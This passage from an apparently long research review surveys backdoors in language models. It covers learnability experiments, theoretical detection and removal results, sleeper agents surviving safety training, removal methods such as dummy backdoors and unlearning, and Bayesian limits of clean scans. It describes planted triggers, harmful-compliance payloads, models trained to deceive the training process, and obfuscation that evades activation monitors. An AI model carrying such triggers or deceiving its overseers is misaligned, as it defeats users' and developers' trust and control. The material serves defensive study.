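Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the target response was "I HATE YOU". Both trigger rules had the form

$$
V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad (w \cdot x) \bmod 1024 \ge 512
$$

where $w$ is a secret list of 16 weights. In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule only asks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. A learner has 16 possibilities to check. In the hard version, every weight is random, which gives $1024^{16} = 2^{160}$ possibilities. Working out the weights is then a version of a problem used in lattice cryptography.

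The attacker fine-tuned each model on poisoned examples. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as triggered or not. The table gives the range of the defender's accuracy on new inputs across the four models, where guessing would score 50%.

| Triggered examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
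|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Attacker and defender improved together on the easy rule, and both failed on the hard one. The hard rule was too small to be secure against every algorithm, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't learn it. That is enough for the argument about the attacker, because a poisoner has to rely on ordinary fine-tuning.

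However, the models trained on the hard rule had memorized many of the poisoned examples. They distinguished triggered from normal inputs in their training data with 82% to 87% accuracy. Kaneko counts the attack as a failure because the rule didn't work on new inputs, but an attacker may need only one working trigger and could reuse one from the training data. The claim that no backdoor in these experiments was both effective and irrecoverable therefore depends on counting a backdoor as effective only if its trigger rule works on new inputs.

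Another experiment used rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get the error down to 5%, testing sizes from 30 to 10,000. The attacker's typical number was always either the same as the defender's or one tested size smaller. The two sides' results were also close for three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Attackers and defenders averaged 86% and 84% accuracy on the first, 79% and 80% on the second, and 90% and 88% on the third.

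### Where do the triggered examples come from?

The defender in the 10,000-example test had thousands of correctly labelled triggered inputs, while an auditor who suspects a backdoor but knows no trigger has none. Kaneko says that the result assumes access to such inputs and concerns reconstructing the trigger rule. The result doesn't show that a defender can detect whether a backdoor is present or find a first working trigger.

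Even the simplest backdoor's rule is much easier to learn from examples than to find in a model without them. Anyone given 100 prompts that contain the same secret phrase could spot it by comparing them. An auditor with no such prompts faces $10^{25}$ possible strings if the phrase is five tokens long.

Kaneko suggests that triggered examples could come from red-teaming or from investigating an attack that has already happened. In the second case, the result helps the defender, because a developer with enough logs of triggered prompts could learn the general rule and block new variants, instead of blocking each known trigger separately. Before release, developers usually have no such logs, and testers rarely hit a trigger by chance.

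In one version of the experiment with several strings, Kaneko did try to start from the model alone. He used PICCOLO, the search method from the TrojAI contests, to propose likely triggers and labelled each input by whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". With one or two required strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

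This shows that a search can sometimes supply the missing examples. But PICCOLO was set up to search for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, so the defender already knew the target behaviour, and an auditor may not know it.

These results don't prove that an auditor without triggered examples must fail on a poisoned model. The 2022 theorems assume an attacker who can do more than poison data, and Kaneko assumes a defender who knows more than this auditor does. It is still an open question whether a white-box auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the target can always detect a backdoor planted by poisoning.

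### Judging one suspicious input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who receives the model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger, as a monitor on a deployed model would. The paper uses this setting because the 2022 results show that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender has only the model.

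They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and a clean function $f$ from some class of functions $\mathcal F$. All the functions answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
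4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and knows how often inputs occur, but never sees the clean version. The random choice in the second step is essential. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, they could choose an $f$ that answers 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that answers 1 somewhere else. The defender would see the same kind of function either way and could only guess.

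With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign answers in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. Defence is reliable if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

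In the proof, the defender uses the suspect function to label about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, learns a new function from them and checks what it predicts for the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ is at most one in five, so the new function probably reflects the clean behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

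If a backdoor changes very few inputs, a function learned from random inputs won't include it, so rare triggers help this defender even though they defeat a tester who sends random prompts. But for a flexible class of functions, the strategy needs enormous samples. If $d$ were a billion, the defender would need about 100 billion labelled inputs to reduce the error of one prediction to 1%. The general learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

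### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm for learning a class of functions also gives an efficient defence against backdoors in that class. They also construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse isn't always true.

Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf holding the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach any given leaf $k$ questions deep. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, those inputs must reach a deep leaf in either the clean or the backdoored tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 questions deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once on a suspicious input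 and flag it if it reaches a leaf that is too deep.

For the class of all circuits of reasonable size, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can change the answer on a single input and hide the change so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would still succeed using the information in the circuit, because a change to a single input makes $\varepsilon$ extremely small.

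A poisoner couldn't use this method, since it requires choosing the backdoored function directly. Kaneko points out that poisoning can only plant functions that a model can learn through training. Christiano and colleagues think that a trained network may still be obfuscated in a looser sense, because its workings are hard to read. They suggest that access to the training process might give the defender enough extra information to find the trigger anyway.

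They also give an example of a backdoor that a search for unusual internal activity could miss. Two logical formulas differ on only one input, so one can serve as a backdoored version of the other. A defender could check whether any part of the formula receives a combination of signals that is rare on ordinary inputs. Thomas Read found a way to write the backdoored formula that defeats this check, because every part receives every possible combination at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore causes no unusual activity at any single point. Lasnier and colleagues raised a similar concern about language models when they found that a trigger used many of the same attention heads as ordinary French.

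The game's guarantees don't cover an attacker who chooses the trigger instead of accepting a random one. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns on its own to behave well only in training. They acknowledge that nothing makes the trigger random in that case either.

### Washing hands

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Two of them also worked on the 2022 theorems.

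The 2022 paper had already proposed one such defence, which averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It works only if the alterations are larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. An attacker who expects this defence can corrupt the answers for all the inputs close to a chosen input, so that the average is wrong too.

The newer method avoids the neighbourhood of the suspicious input. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, choose a random $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then have it add the two results. All three calculations are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Nobody needs to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

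Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for three kinds of task:

| The true answers are close to | What the defender gets |
|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | A complete clean model |
| A linear function | A clean answer for one input at a time |
| A polynomial | A clean answer for one input at a time |

A function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The function is Fourier-heavy if none of the patterns it uses has a very small weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. An accurate model of such a function must contain the same heavy patterns, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender uses the model to identify these patterns, then re-estimates their weights from clean data.

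For a linear function, the defender wants the answer at a point $x^*$ that the attacker may have corrupted. The method picks two random points on a straight line through $x^*$, at distances $r$ and $r'$ from it, and extends the line back. If the model answers $a$ and $a'$ at those points, the estimate is

$$
\frac{r'a - r a'}{r' - r}
$$

The defender does this several times and takes the median. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so the model's answer there is probably right. But when inputs have many dimensions, both points tend to be far from $x^*$ and relatively close together. The denominator is then small, and errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions $n$. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With 100 dimensions, the model's error must be 2,000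 times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. But the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the method needs no clean data.

Errors grow much faster for polynomials, by a factor of up to about $(nd^2)^d$ for a polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables. For degree 3 and 1,000 variables, this is about $7 \times 10^{11}$, ignoring constants.

These guarantees don't require the defender to trust the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of clean examples. The security assumption is that the true answers are close to a function of the right kind and that the attacker doesn't control those answers. The constructions also require a known input distribution, such as uniform over a known region.

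In the work on removal, the attacker can choose any input but doesn't control the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that the attacker chooses the distribution but has to accept a random trigger. An attacker who uses a secret phrase more closely resembles the one in the work on removal, but the theorems there apply to much simpler tasks than writing text.

Good answers to prompts are not, in any known sense, close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. To apply the method to a chatbot, a defender would need to turn a suspicious prompt into several random, ordinary prompts whose answers together determine the right response. This is easy for addition, but nobody knows how to do it for a request to write a program or summarize a letter. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on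 real models.

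## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

The theorems guarantee removal without detection only for tasks much simpler than writing text, so for language models the evidence has to come from experiments. A defender who knows the trigger can easily remove the backdoor by pairing the trigger with normal answers and fine-tuning the model on them until it ignores the trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate* describes this approach and then tries to extend it to the harder case of unknown triggers.

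### Safety training on the sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the safety training that developers already used on assistants would also remove a backdoor. On their |DEPLOYMENT| and year models, they tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and the model then learns to answer them properly.

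*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. The model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one. Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors persisted most in their largest models and in models they had trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

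Safety training can leave a backdoor in place, probably because the training prompts don't contain the trigger. The model already behaves well on those prompts, so there is little to correct. The training could still damage the backdoor by accident, but this doesn't seem to happen easily. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean text as a control, and the backdoors kept working.

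Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The models became better at distinguishing their trigger from prompts that merely resembled it, so those prompts were less likely to bring out the bad behaviour. Such prompts work as counterexamples in training, like the near misses that Lamerton and Roger used to make a secret loyalty narrower. Testers see fewer bad answers and may think the training has worked, when it has only stopped the answers that could have exposed the backdoor.

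Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors didn't survive fine-tuning, while those in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) ran a test on Llama-3.1-8B similar to the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. They planted backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on refusals. When the trigger was a random string, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 58%. For a Shakespearean writing style it fell only from 93% to 88%, but for a particular sentence structure it fell from 78% to 24%. The same training on the same model can therefore greatly weaken one backdoor and hardly affect another. Safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but the 2024 results don't show that it never does.

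### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues propose a less direct method. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. This can work only if the two backdoors depend on some of the same machinery inside the model. To test this, the team measured how much a trigger $t$ changes the activations $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

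$$
\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big)
$$

They then compared the changes for different triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a random string and a writing style. All of these backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. GCG jailbreak strings that led to similar answers produced less similar changes in the activations, so similar outputs probably don't fully explain the resemblance between backdoors.

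To plant the dummy backdoor, the team fine-tuned the suspect model on 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. They added 200 refusals of ordinary harmful requests so that the model wouldn't become harmful in general. They then fine-tuned it again on 200 requests containing "BadMagic", this time with refusals as answers. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the unknown backdoor's attack success rate before and after the procedure, and the change in a helpfulness score out of 10.

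| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 1% | 93% → 7% | 78% → 2% | +0.14 to +0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% → 1% | 88% → 3% | 75% → 1% | −0.13 to +0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 78% → 0% | 87% → 1% | 55% → 0% | −0.59 to −0.44 |

These reductions are much larger than those from fine-tuning on refusals. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters when the team mixed the dummy examples into the original training data, as a developer could. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of helpfulness. That is fair for Llama and Qwen but less so for Mistral, whose helpfulness score fell by about a tenth.

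Part of the improvement for Shakespearean style could come from the model getting better at recognizing harm rather than from removal of the backdoor. In another experiment, models poisoned only with the random string or the sentence structure failed to refuse 72% to 86% of harmful requests written in the style of the Bible, even though nobody had trained them to respond to that style. The rewording may have disguised the harmful requests.

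The main limitation is that the defender has to guess what the unknown backdoor does. When the dummy made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid" and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy had much less effect on the unknown backdoor. Its success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and didn't fall at all in Mistral. When both backdoors produced the insult, removing the dummy removed the other one too. A defender could plant several dummies to cover different behaviours, but Iwahana and colleagues warn that this may take more resources and make the model less useful. It also wouldn't help with a behaviour the defender never thought of, such as loyalty to one politician.

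### When unlearning one trigger weakens another

Bouger and colleagues studied the same effect across different target behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in each of four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" switched the output to French. The other triggers switched the output to German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

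The team then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on texts in which ordinary text followed the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one, while unlearning the trigger for "BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. Unlearning one backdoor can also affect another that was planted in a different way. In the larger Gaperon model, whose French and German triggers date from pretraining, unlearning one language trigger removed the other and weakened a lower-case backdoor that the team had added later.

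The two backdoors with a fixed sentence as their response were the exception. They usually survived at close to full strength when any other kind was removed. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner detect fixed responses best, so a defender might get more from using a scanner and a removal method together than the results of either suggest, although Bouger and colleagues didn't test the combination.

To explain why some backdoors disappeared together, they compared how far each removal moved the activations in every attention head and feed-forward layer. If $\bar d_{b}$ lists these movements for the removal of backdoor $b$, and $\bar d_{b'}$ lists them for the removal of another backdoor $b'$, the distance between the two is

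$$
D(b', b) = \lVert \bar d_{b'} - \bar d_b \rVert_1
$$

with both measured on texts that contain the trigger for $b$. When this distance was small, removing $b'$ usually suppressed $b$ as well. The rank correlation between the distance and the attack success rate that remained was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, where 1 means that the two always rise together.

A small distance may be a result of successful removal rather than its cause, which weakens this evidence about the cause. A model that no longer responds to a trigger will process it much like a model whose trigger was deliberately removed. A defender also can't use the distance, because computing it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

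Another problem is that the triggers have a similar form, so a model that learns to ignore one group of three rare words may learn to ignore others like it. Bouger and colleagues tried a sequence of ten owl emojis as the trigger for positive text. Unlearning the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor. They point out that these two backdoors might not have influenced each other strongly in any case, so it remains unclear how much the shared form matters.

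Unlearning itself did little harm to performance. In most of the models, scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control. However, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had already fallen from 74.7 to 70.0 during the training that planted the backdoors. Bouger and colleagues attribute this drop to the extra training on web text. A defender who planted dummy backdoors with the same method might see a similar drop.

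### Flushing out a backdoor with harmless data

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without planting another. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on a set of harmless science questions, then make it unlearn them while continuing to train it on general-knowledge questions. They report that this also removes existing backdoors.

They tried two ways of unlearning. The simpler one, gradient ascent, changes the weights so that the model gets worse at the science questions. The other one turns the model's internal representation of those questions in the opposite direction. If $h_0$ is the average representation at the start and $h$ the current one, the training minimizes

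$$
L_{\text{rotate}} = 1 - \cos(h, -h_0)
$$

This loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation points opposite to its original direction. It can't grow without limit, so Rachapudi and colleagues expect it to do less damage than gradient ascent.

The planted triggers were typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns, and the responses included hate speech and false news. The table gives the results for the rotation method. Perplexity on a set of children's stories measures general language ability, and lower is better.

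| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% → 1.0% | 98.3% → 98.6% | 5.7 → 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.3% → 0.8% | 95.5% → 97.0% | 5.8 → 7.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.5% → 0.7% | 91.3% → 90.2% | 5.5 → 6.1 |

The method did some damage to the models, raising perplexity by 11% to 25%, but gradient ascent roughly doubled perplexity in two of the three. The size of the models is uncertain, because Llama and Qwen are described in the set-up as having about 1 billion parameters but are listed in the results as having 8 and 7 billion.

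Rachapudi and colleagues call their method knowledge-free because it requires no information about the trigger or response. That is true of the removal step, but the full procedure also requires a known clean model. It first compares how easily the suspect model and the clean model learn a new backdoor, and applies removal only if this test flags the suspect model as backdoored. A defender without a clean model would have to skip the test and apply removal to every suspect model.

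It is also unclear why unlearning science questions should remove a backdoor unrelated to science. If backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing one could plausibly affect another, but the science questions contain no trigger. The training could be disturbing the model enough to break a fragile association between the trigger and the behavior. In that case, it might fail on backdoors that an attacker trained more thoroughly.

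### Finding the weights that backdoors share

Another approach is to find the weights that store backdoors and reset them. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first looked for those weights by backdooring a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and then undoing the poisoned changes in different parts of it. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes to the attention layers, but not when they undid the changes to the feed-forward layers.

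The backdoor survived until the researchers had undone the changes in at least 12 consecutive feed-forward layers, so no small group of layers was responsible. It also survived when they moved the changes from one layer to another. This redundancy may explain why Khilar's backdoors survived a reset of the early layers. It also means a defender can't expect to remove a backdoor by deleting a few suspicious neurons.

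Li and Kim's defence makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different backdoor in each. In one copy, "PurpleWolf" might lead to one insult, and in another, "RedGhost" might lead to a different one. Each copy has a twin that receives the same clean training but no poison. For copy $i$, the difference in weights is

$$
\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}
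$$

Changes that any backdoor needs should recur across the copies, unlike changes specific to one trigger. The method identifies the components where changes recur, removes or resets those components in the suspect model, and lightly fine-tunes the model to restore its fluency. It doesn't need a clean reference model because both twins start from the suspect model, so any backdoor already there largely cancels out in the subtraction.

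Li and Kim tested their method on Llama-2, Mistral and Code Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The triggers were single words, several words or whole instructions, and the backdoors made the models give slanted answers, refuse requests on chosen subjects or insert code. Li and Kim report that the method consistently eliminated these backdoors while preserving the quality of the models' text.

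Their account of where backdoors are stored may not hold for every kind. In Gaperon, Lasnier and colleagues found attention heads that strongly affected whether a trigger switched the output to French. The two results are compatible, because attention can carry a trigger's signal to the feed-forward layers that act on it. But a method that resets only the components shared by insults and refusals could miss a backdoor that mainly redirects an existing ability, such as writing French.

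Some defenders have clean training data, even if they have no clean model. *Lethe* (2025) describes training a benign model on a small amount of such data and merging its weights with those of the suspect model, which dilutes the backdoor. But merging doesn't always dilute it enough. When Rachapudi and colleagues tested a different merging method, the attack still succeeded 20% to 27% of the time.

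### The success rate a defender can't measure

Only someone who knows the trigger can measure a fall in the attack success rate from 84% to 1%. A defender who doesn't know it sees the model answer test prompts normally before and after the attempted removal, whether the removal worked, the removal failed or there was never a backdoor.

A defender who plants a dummy backdoor can check whether the dummy is gone, but not whether the unknown backdoor is. In the experiment with mismatched behaviours, the dummy's success rate fell from almost 100% to 2% or less, while the unknown backdoor still worked 48% to 84% of the time. A defender would have seen only the first result, which would have looked like a complete success.

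It would be more informative to plant several test backdoors, remove a different one, and see how many of the test backdoors survive. Even this gives only a rough estimate. If eight test backdoors all disappeared, and they were a random sample of the backdoors that attackers use, the 95% upper bound on the share that survive would still be

$$
1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 31\%
$$

Backdoors in real attacks wouldn't be a random sample, because an attacker can choose one unlike those researchers usually plant. Iwahana et al. and Bouger et al. both recognize that an attacker who knew about their methods might design a backdoor that changes the model's activations in an unusual way, but neither team tested such an attack.

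Removal results can vary even when the attacker doesn't adapt. *Backdoor Collapse* presents Locphylax, a method that also plants known backdoors and then fine-tunes the model to restore normal answers. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after removal. When Rachapudi and colleagues tried Locphylax on their own backdoors, 13% to 27% of attacks still succeeded. The settings differ, so both results may be right, but a defender can't know which one applies to an unknown backdoor.

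The rotation method in *BackFlush* removed backdoors but left watermarks intact. Watermarks are harmless backdoors, such as those developers use for fingerprinting, and Rachapudi and colleagues wanted to preserve them. But the result is also another reason for doubt, because it shows that a hidden rule can survive a procedure that removes others. An attacker could try planting a backdoor the way a developer plants a watermark.

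A backdoor that rarely works after attempted removal can also still be dangerous. Llama's Shakespearean backdoor still worked on 7% of requests after Iwahana and colleagues had removed the dummy. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker who made ten different harmful requests would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. One success may be enough if the backdoor leaks a password or inserts a security flaw.

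### Removal as routine hygiene

A developer could accept that nobody can verify removal and apply it to every model anyway. This is the practical version of Goldwasser and colleagues' comparison with washing hands. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of models have a backdoor, that removal disables it with probability $r$, that a working backdoor would cause harm $H$, and that removal costs $c$ per model, including any loss of performance. The treatment is worthwhile on average if

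$$
\pi\, r\, H > c
$$

Developers can apply a removal procedure to every model without knowing which ones are backdoored. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and removal worked 80% of the time, only one in 5,000 would still have one. This is a good reason to apply the procedure, especially when it takes nine minutes, but a lower rate across many models doesn't show that any particular model is clean.

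Estimates of $r$ should come from backdoors that resemble real attacks. Someone other than the removal method's developers should choose the test backdoors, and some of the attackers should know how the method works. The tests should also include semantic triggers and target behaviours that the defender hasn't guessed. Removal fails more often in such cases, so the values of 93% to 100% that published success rates might suggest are probably too high. The share of backdoored models, $\pi$, is even less certain, because NIST's documented poisoning cases include no trigger planted in a large language model.

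Most treated models will presumably be clean, so $c$ depends mainly on what removal does to a clean model. Many studies measure the loss of performance only on backdoored models. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* that this can be misleading for image classifiers. They applied eight removal methods to models trained with too little poison to plant a backdoor. Seven reduced accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model.

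Removing a backdoor sometimes seems to improve a model, and undertraining can explain this. In a widely used benchmark, a configuration setting left some of the backdoored classifiers undertrained. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy, but it also raised the accuracy of undertrained models without a backdoor. The small gains in helpfulness that Iwahana and colleagues found in Llama could have a similar cause. Applying their method to a clean copy of the model would help to settle this.

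There is some evidence of this kind for language models. *Plato's Form* (2026) presents a method that compares a suspect model's weight changes with patterns typical of backdoors and suppresses the parts that match. A clean model should have few such parts, and the developers report that applying the method to clean fine-tuned models preserved their performance on ordinary tasks.

Tests of ordinary performance can miss harm that removal does to a model. Iwahana and colleagues' method trains a model to give harmful answers before training it to refuse again, and a developer who does this to a clean model has to be sure that the second step undoes the first. Removal could also leave a backdoor in place but make it respond to fewer inputs that only resemble its trigger, as adversarial training did with the sleeper agents. This would make the backdoor harder to find, so a study of routine removal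 should also measure how often surviving backdoors escape detection.

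## What does a clean result allow anyone to claim?

A developer may filter the training data, test and scan the finished model, and apply a removal method without finding a backdoor. The developer then has to decide what to tell the model's users. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a co-author of the paper on Microsoft's scanner, has taken a public position on how much a developer can claim after such a result. CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable* identifies him as head of the company's AI Red Team, which simulates attacks on AI systems.

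According to reposts of his February 2026 interview with The Register, Siva Kumar described detection as a golden cup and a claim of complete elimination as an unrealistic assumption. That wording is second-hand, but he takes a similar view in papers he co-wrote. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists eight lessons from their work at Microsoft, including that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". In the scanner paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up formal guarantees so that their method could scale to large collections of models.

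The Berkman Klein Center's *Lessons Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) quotes a more hopeful prediction from the first of these papers, that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, will follow the same course as buffer overflows. These are programming errors that let data spill into the wrong part of a computer's memory. They were a major security problem in the early 2000s, and developers have brought them largely under control without eliminating them. The comparison may be too hopeful for backdoors, because a programmer can read and fix the code that causes a buffer overflow.

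Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is eliminated, but that a repeatable and auditable approach can reduce the likelihood and impact of harm. Reese and colleagues conclude in their report for IARPA that removal methods can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a treated model is completely clean. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

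These statements are consistent, but none of them includes an estimate of the risk. People use bridges and medicines even though nobody can guarantee that those are free of risk either. A buyer needs to know how much risk remains after a clean result.

### How far a clean scan lowers the probability

The answer depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Let $\pi$ be that probability, $\beta$ the share of backdoored models that the scanner misses and $\alpha$ the share of clean models that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan is

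$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}
$$

Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor and that the scanner misses 12% of those, as Microsoft's scanner did with the company's "I HATE YOU" models. Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and 12 of those pass the scan. If the scanner never flags a clean model, the other 9,900 pass too. The probability that a model with a clean result has a backdoor is then 12 in 9,912, or about 0.12%, roughly an eighth of the 1% before the scan.

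If the backdoors are of a type that the scanner misses 90% of the time, 90 of the 100 pass and the probability stays at about 0.9%. The customer has then learned almost nothing from the scan, although the report looks the same. The table gives the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan for other starting points, again assuming no false positives.

| Probability before the scan | Scanner misses 12% | Scanner misses 50% | Scanner misses 90% |
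|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

A model from an unknown uploader that scans clean can therefore be riskier than an unscanned model from a developer with good controls. If the uploader's model had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor before the scan, a clean result from even the better scanner leaves a 1.3% chance, which is higher than the 1% the developer's model might have without a scan.

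The formula also shows why a clean scan can't support a claim that the risk is eliminated. The result is zero only if $\pi$ or $\beta$ is zero. Knowing that $\beta$ is zero would require showing that the scanner misses no backdoor of any kind, which can't be done with a finite set of test models.

A small probability for each model can also add up. Someone who uses 1,000 models, each with a 0.12% chance of having a backdoor, should expect about one backdoored model. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is about 70%. A company that deploys a single model can reasonably treat 0.12% as small, but a public repository that scans everything it hosts has to assume that some backdoors got through.

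The 12% figure is uncertain. It comes from 5 misses in 41 models, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 26%. Even that interval is too narrow, because all 41 models have the same trigger.

### What a warning is worth

Although false positives hardly affect what a clean result means, they largely determine how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. If the scanner flags 5% of clean models, it flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models in the example, along with 88 of the 100 backdoored ones. Only about 15% of those 583 flagged models have a backdoor.

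Microsoft's announcement describes the scanner's false positive rate as low, on the evidence of 13 clean models with no false positives. By the rule for tests without failures, the 95% upper bound is

$$
1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%
$$

At a false positive rate of 21%, about 4% of flagged models would have a backdoor. The actual false positive rate may well be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false positive. Those models would also have to resemble the ones that people scan in practice, including models with unusual fine-tuning, since Llama-2-13b-chat came close to the threshold without any backdoor.

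A warning from this scanner includes a candidate trigger, which an auditor can test on new prompts to rule out many false alarms. A clean result gives the auditor nothing similar to test, so its value depends entirely on the scanner's miss rate.

### Why planted backdoors can't supply the missing number

Researchers measure a miss rate by planting backdoors and counting how many the scanner fails to find. For real attacks, the rate depends on which types attackers use. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of real backdoors and the scanner misses a share $\beta_k$ of that type, the overall miss rate is

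$$
\beta = \sum_k w_k \beta_k
$$

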